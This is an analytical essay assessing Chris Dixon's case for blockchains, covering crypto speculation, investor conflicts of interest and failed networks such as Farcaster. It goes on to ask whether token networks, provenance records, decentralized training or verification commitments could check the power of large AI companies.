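Dixon answers complaints about speculation by saying that crypto has two cultures. In *Top crypto investor Chris Dixon on 'the computer versus the casino'* (Dixon, 2024), an excerpt from his book, he says that the "computer" culture wants to build networks, while the "casino" culture wants to gamble on tokens. He blames the casino culture for disasters such as the collapse of the exchange FTX and wants regulators to restrain that culture.

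Karpf thinks this is too lenient on the builders. His example is Axie Infinity, a video game in which people bought digital creatures and earned tokens by playing. It had a real product, so it wasn't pure gambling, but players spent thousands of dollars on the promise of making a living from it and lost their money when the game's economy collapsed. Karpf calls it a Ponzi scheme. A game whose players expect to take out more than they put in needs a constant supply of new money.

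Dixon's own reasoning makes the two cultures hard to separate. He argues that people don't own something unless they can sell it, so tokens have to be tradable. But any tradable token can attract speculators, even one from the most serious project. He is open to a compromise that would ban resale of a new network's tokens for several years, or until the network reached certain milestones. That would probably discourage speculators, but Karpf's developer, who is paid in tokens, couldn't use those wages for rent until the ban ended.

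Dixon and Karpf also disagree about take rates. Dixon says Facebook's take rate is 100 percent because it shares none of its advertising revenue with users. Karpf replies that a take rate is a cut of a payment between two other parties, like the house's share of a poker pot. Facebook sells advertising and gives people a free service, and Karpf doesn't expect it to pay him for reading. Karpf is right about ordinary users. Dixon has a better case for professional creators, because YouTube shares advertising revenue with people who make videos, and creators can reasonably compare Facebook with YouTube.

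A low take rate can also mislead because it leaves out dilution. A network can charge customers little and cover its costs by issuing tokens, as Helium now plans to do, but the new tokens dilute existing holders' stakes.

### Does it matter that Dixon is an investor?

White says the book is full of praise for companies a16z has backed but never discloses the investments. Dixon also leaves out his firm's part in building the web he condemns. Karpf adds that Dixon calls OpenSea's and Substack's fees appropriately low without mentioning that a16z is a major investor in both.

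Readers of Dixon's book would know he is a venture capitalist, since the dust jacket mentions his place at the top of a Forbes ranking, but they couldn't tell which of his examples he stood to profit from. He has been more open elsewhere. In the interview with George he identified several crypto projects as a16z investments, and in *The long game for crypto* he listed others, including Coinbase and Uniswap.

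A conflict of interest is a good reason to check someone's evidence and ask what they left out, but it can't show that their argument is wrong. White's fact-checking is more damaging because it found an error that would matter just as much if Dixon had no money in crypto. Dixon writes that the video game industry sold $36 billion in virtual goods in 2018, compared with $3.5 billion in merchandise for the music industry. White looked up the source and found that the $36 billion covered all video game revenue except hardware, including the games themselves.

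Dixon's firm, a16z, invests in AI companies as well as blockchains. It led a funding round for the French AI company Mistral in December 2023 and took part in a $6 billion round for Elon Musk's xAI in May 2024. If blockchains weakened the leading AI companies, some of a16z's other investments would suffer, so Dixon's warnings about AI can't be dismissed as a simple sales pitch. Karpf mocks Dixon but believes that he means what he says.

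### Too early, or unwanted?

Dixon attributes the lack of uses outside finance partly to sequence, with payments and savings coming first. In the same a16z crypto post of February 2026, he also says that years of scams, "extractive behavior" and hostile regulation have made people distrust tokens. He says the GENIUS Act, the US law on stablecoins (tokens designed to keep a steady value, usually one dollar), made stablecoins respectable almost overnight, and he hopes a broader law will do the same for other tokens.

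Qureshi, the Dragonfly partner, had a simpler explanation: nobody wanted the products.

The scams and the regulators can't explain much by themselves, because financial products faced them too. *A crypto social media network's failure raises an awkward question* (Roberts, 2026) notes that Bitcoin, stablecoins and decentralized lending and trading all found large markets in those years. Dixon therefore has to rely mainly on his argument about sequence.

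Roberts was writing about Farcaster, a social network built to let users control their data and identity. It's about as close as anyone has come to building what Dixon's book describes. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2024. In January 2026 its founders gave up, arranged for another company to take over the protocol and promised to return $180 million to investors. Roberts writes that Farcaster never attracted much of an audience beyond bots and a small group of venture capitalists. People kept using X, TikTok and Reddit, which had millions of users and better apps.

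Farcaster's failure supports Qureshi's position, though not conclusively. Dixon could say that the network arrived before enough people had wallets, or that any new social network would struggle against X. But Dixon argues that open networks lost to the platforms largely because they couldn't pay for growth, and lack of money wasn't Farcaster's problem.

Helium is better evidence for Dixon. In Blockworks' *'Where Is the Revenue?' Helium Investors Inquire*, one of its backers said in 2022 that the network was building infrastructure first and wasn't meant to earn revenue yet. Customers did come later, though for a different service. Token rewards had paid for coverage before anyone wanted to buy it, which is what Dixon says tokens are good for. However, the carriers wanted cheap coverage, not a share in a network. According to Helium Mobile, most of the people whose phones now use Helium have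 "never heard the word 'Helium' in their lives".

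## Can blockchains limit the power of large AI companies?

White complains in Citation Needed that Dixon proposes blockchains for paying creators and exposing deepfakes without mentioning the parts of those problems that a blockchain can't solve or might make worse. She also checked the sources for his claim that AI companies could pay for their own material, and that this already happens in "content farms", buildings full of workers who produce text to train AI. He cites two articles from 2023, but neither supports him. The New York Times article mentions only that OpenAI trains partly on content from human trainers, and the MIT Technology Review article describes junk websites that use AI-written text to attract advertising. Still, Dixon was roughly right that AI companies pay for human work on training data. Meta paid nearly $15 billion in June 2025 for 49 percent of Scale AI, a data-labeling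 company, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*.

Their survey covers all four of Dixon's proposals. It comes from IC3, a blockchain research initiative that industry partners help fund, and several of its authors work for crypto companies, so they have little reason to disparage blockchains.

### Paying creators

Dixon's example of a way to pay creators is Story, a project his firm has backed. Suppose an illustrator registers a character on Story and asks for 10 percent of the revenue from any remix. A small studio can accept those terms without hiring a lawyer or negotiating. In George and Dixon, Dixon contrasts this with the $100 million he says OpenAI paid the picture agency Shutterstock, a kind of deal only large companies can make. Story could be an improvement for buyers who want to pay.

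But an AI company can copy the character from a web page and ignore the terms. A smart contract can only move tokens that somebody has placed under its control, so it can't make the company pay, and the illustrator would have to sue. Dixon says that Story relies on existing copyright law and that its blockchain record mirrors a legal agreement. He also says the law hasn't settled whether an AI system copies a work or learns from it, and he expects Congress to decide. The illustrator's claim would then depend on whether Congress requires permission for training, and registering the character on a blockchain wouldn't change that.

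Controlling access may work better. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, introduced a feature that lets site owners charge AI crawlers for each visit. The feature doesn't depend on a blockchain, but it puts another big company between websites and AI companies. It also can't recover pages that AI companies have already copied.

Unpublished data is easier to protect. A hospital could let a company train a model on its records without handing over a copy, by running the training inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. Allen and colleagues think markets for such data are still open to competition because no company dominates them. Dixon's argument about launching networks applies to these markets, since sellers go where the buyers are. But the survey found that many existing blockchain data markets set their prices centrally, and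 that it was unclear what decentralization had changed apart from the method of payment.

### Proving who is human

World, another a16z investment, gives people a cryptographic credential after an iris scan or a passport check. A website could ask for this credential instead of making visitors solve a puzzle. Visitors can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that they are on the list of verified people without revealing anything else, including who they are.

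The credential proves that a person enrolled once, but not that the same person is using it now. Someone could sell theirs to a spammer for $50. At that price, if the site allows one account per credential, a spammer who wants 10,000 accounts has to find 10,000 sellers and pay them $500,000 in total. The system would make bots more expensive without keeping them out. The survey calls existing defenses against fake identities imperfect.

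World is also a strange counterweight to the big AI companies because Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded it. If it became the standard proof of humanity, a project with close ties to OpenAI would have great influence over how people qualify. A blockchain can keep the list of credentials intact, but somebody still has to decide which scanners and documents to trust.

### Records of where media came from

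Suppose a photographer takes a picture of an empty polling station and stores its fingerprint on a blockchain. The fingerprint is a short string of characters computed from the file, and changing one pixel produces a different string. If somebody later adds a queue and passes the picture off as the original, anyone who compares the altered file's fingerprint with the one on the blockchain will see that they don't match.

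If the polling station was empty because it hadn't opened yet, but the caption says that nobody came to vote, the fingerprint still matches. It would also match if the photographer had made the whole scene with an image generator before registering it. The record shows only that the file hasn't changed since noon, not that the picture is true. A mismatch can also mislead, because a messaging app that compresses the picture changes its fingerprint even though nobody has tampered with it.

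A standard called C2PA addresses the same problem with signed metadata. The camera or editing program attaches a cryptographically signed statement of where the file came from and how it was edited. A reader's software can check the signature without a blockchain. The one advantage of putting a copy of the statement on a blockchain is that the copy survives if a website strips the metadata from the file.

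Either way, readers have to trust the device that signed. Allen and colleagues point out that someone can display an AI-generated image on a good monitor and photograph it with a C2PA camera, which will certify it as a genuine photograph. Dixon's op-ed for a16z crypto proposes storing "attestations from trusted sources", so he too accepts that somebody has to vouch for the content. Signatures and attestations might help readers judge pictures, but they would leave the companies behind the image generators as powerful as before.

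### Sharing computers

Gensyn is the network for sharing spare computers that Dixon described to George. In its report *GPT Home*, Gensyn hopes that researchers will publish openly again because they will no longer have to earn back huge computing bills.

Bittensor is a larger network that pays for AI work in tokens. Each of its subnets is devoted to one task, such as generating text or predicting the shapes of proteins. Participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. The miners share 41% of the new tokens that go to a subnet, the validators share another 41%, and the subnet's owner gets 18%. In March 2026, Bittensor had 128 active subnets and its main token had a market value of about $3.4 billion, according to *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026).

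Validators' scores count in proportion to their stake, the tokens they have locked up or attracted from other holders. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) examined daily records for 121,567 wallets up to 12 February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1 percent of wallets held 90 percent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 percent of wallets together held a majority of the stake.

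Stake also predicted earnings better than quality did. The correlation between miners' stake and their rewards was between 0.5 and 0.8 in most subnets, while the correlation between their quality scores and rewards was only 0.1 to 0.3 (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one). Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they may not be neutral. The day after their data end, Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, and the concentration may have fallen since.

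Other AI tokens have drawn similar criticism. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, calls much of the field an "illusion of decentralized AI" because most of the computing happens outside the blockchain. This is not a serious flaw by itself, since running a large model on a blockchain would force every node to repeat the calculation. The bigger problem is that, in Mafrur's view, people use the tokens mainly for speculation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) supports that view and adds that one project, Virtuals Protocol, accounts for about 90 percent of the combined market value of 13 AI-agent tokens.

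### How large a model can volunteers train?

Running a finished model on scattered machines is fairly easy, but training one that way is hard. During training, many chips each process some of the data and then combine their results to adjust the model. They do this several times a second, as Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains, so over ordinary internet connections the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Newer methods let each site make many adjustments on its own before sharing a compressed summary of the changes.

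These methods have improved quickly. In November 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over the internet. By March 2026 another group had trained one with 72 billion, in a run that anyone could join or leave. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that this model is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size, which contradicts sceptics who thought volunteers could never train a serious model.

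The leading companies work on a much larger scale, though. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as Covenant-72B. Electricity may be a better measure of scale, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* put OpenAI's data center in Abilene, Texas, at 240 megawatts, with plans to reach 1,200. If a home computer with a good graphics card draws half a kilowatt, it would take 480,000 of them running day and night to match the smaller figure, without accounting for time lost to slow connections.

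Large companies can also use decentralized training. Epoch AI outlines how a 10-gigawatt training run could be split among a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart. Its later article *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that Microsoft and Google are already building linked data centers that could train models this way. So progress in decentralized training won't necessarily narrow the gap between volunteers and large companies, and could even widen it, because large companies can afford fast private links.

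Cost is the other unknown. Shared networks advertise low hourly prices for chips, but a chip that spends half its time waiting costs twice as much per hour of work. The IC3 survey found that projects rarely report the full cost of a training run. According to the survey, shared networks are likely to do best on small jobs and on running finished models when nobody needs an instant answer, such as summarizing meetings overnight.

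### Who decides what an AI company does?

Suppose a company has trained a model that its testers think could help criminals break into banks. Today the company decides whether to release it, within any legal limits. Could a blockchain give that decision to a wider group?

Token holders could vote on an AI company's decisions. But Uniswap's votes take effect automatically only because the exchange itself runs on the blockchain. An AI model is a set of files on a company's servers, and a vote can't delete them or keep them there. The company could deposit tokens that it would forfeit if it couldn't prove that it had obeyed the vote. But methods for proving how a company trained a model are still far from ready for the largest models, and the deposit would have to be worth more than the company could gain by disobeying.

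Above all, the company would have to agree to the arrangement. The best-known critics of web3 didn't raise this objection, but Allen and colleagues write that established AI developers have "limited commercial incentive to cede control" unless regulators or competitors push them.

Past experiments in public consultation support the critics. In a project that involved Anthropic, members of the public proposed and voted on principles for a model to follow, and the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the standard principles. OpenAI paid for similar experiments. None of this work needed a blockchain, so AI companies already have ways to share control if they want to, but according to the survey they haven't put such methods into practice in any meaningful way.

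The public can reasonably say how much risk it will accept, but few people can judge whether a test measures that risk well. Weighting votes by tokens would give the most say to the largest holders, who may know no more about testing than anyone else.

Blockchains could make it harder to assign liability for harm done by AI. If an AI agent with its own wallet defrauds someone on a network with no operator, nobody can reverse the payment or suspend the account, and it may be unclear whom to sue. Spreading out training has a similar drawback. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that big data centers give governments a convenient way to control AI, because they are easy to find and have few owners. If shared computing worked as well as Dixon hopes, it would weaken both the large companies and anyone trying to regulate them.

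### Checking models and paying websites

Cryptography related to blockchains may be more useful against AI companies than token networks are. A company might advertise one model and serve customers a cheaper one. To show that it hasn't, it can publish a cryptographic commitment to its model's parameters, a kind of fingerprint that it can't change later. With each answer it also commits to a record of the calculation, and the customer checks a randomly chosen part of that record against the original commitment. This adds only milliseconds and would catch a company that swapped models, though not yet one that fabricated the whole record.

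A regulator could require such checks. They would show which model had run but not whether it was safe, and a blockchain would only be a convenient place to publish the commitments. Still, the checks would limit what an AI company could do unnoticed, which most of Dixon's proposals would not do.

Payments by AI agents are the other promising use. The web's designers reserved an error code, 402, for "Payment Required", but paying a few cents per page never caught on because people didn't want to keep deciding whether a page was worth it. An agent can decide instantly within a budget. A newer protocol, x402, revives the idea, mostly with stablecoins. Dixon told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that AI systems can't open bank accounts and newer blockchains can transfer money in about a second for about a cent.

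If a recipe site charged agents two cents per visit, 100,000 visits a month would bring in $2,000, or $1,000 after that transfer fee. This money could replace some of the income sites lose when chatbots answer questions directly. Smaller AI companies could pay on the same terms as the largest, without negotiating a contract with every site.

But software can also make payments through the ordinary financial system, and in August 2026 the IC3 survey still called for crypto's supporters to provide measurements showing that crypto payments are better. Stablecoin payments are also subject to central control, since Circle and Tether, the main issuers, can freeze their coins.

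Thompson's argument about OpenSea suggests that even if anyone can accept an agent's money, the company that makes the agent influences which sites it visits and how much it pays. If most people use one of three or four agents, a recipe site that doesn't lower its price from two cents to a tenth of a cent may lose most of its visitors.

### Antitrust and open models

Karpf would rather use the law. He argues that Bill Gates was able to build a software business because an antitrust settlement had restrained IBM, and he makes a similar argument about Bell Labs and computer hardware. He also suggests the law could require platforms to let competitors connect to them, which would give users some of the freedom that Dixon expects from blockchains. Karpf admits that Congress is broken and the courts are weakening the regulators, but he thinks repairing these institutions is at least as likely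 to succeed as Dixon's plan. That is a guess, though antitrust law has broken up concentrations of power in computing before.

Karpf doesn't apply either remedy to AI, but antitrust enforcement looks more useful there than forcing chatbots to connect with one another. Dixon concedes that people can switch between chatbots fairly easily, so connecting them would change less than it would for social networks. Antitrust enforcement can address who owns the computing power. Allen and colleagues cite research on AI companies that adopted unusual structures to protect a social mission and then came under pressure from investors who controlled the computing power the companies needed. A regulator could restrict such investments.

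Dixon's first choice for AI was strong open-source AI, ahead of antitrust or blockchains, and he has accepted that websites' lost traffic could also be remedied without crypto. Open-weight models address the concentration more directly than any of his four proposals. DeepSeek-R1 can run on sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, so a university or a small government could run it. Once they have the files, the developer can't raise the price or take the model away.

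Cowen objected that somebody still manages an open model. Dixon replied that it matters whether a country can change the model for itself. He is right that this matters, but the country still depends on the developer for the next version. Dixon had raised this worry in George and Dixon, calling the supply of open models "a little fragile" because the companies behind them could change course at any time and often keep their data private.

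Shared computing could help limit the power of large AI companies. It can already supply machines for running open models, and it might eventually supply the models too. Covenant-72B is small by the leading companies' standards, but its makers trained it without a giant data center.
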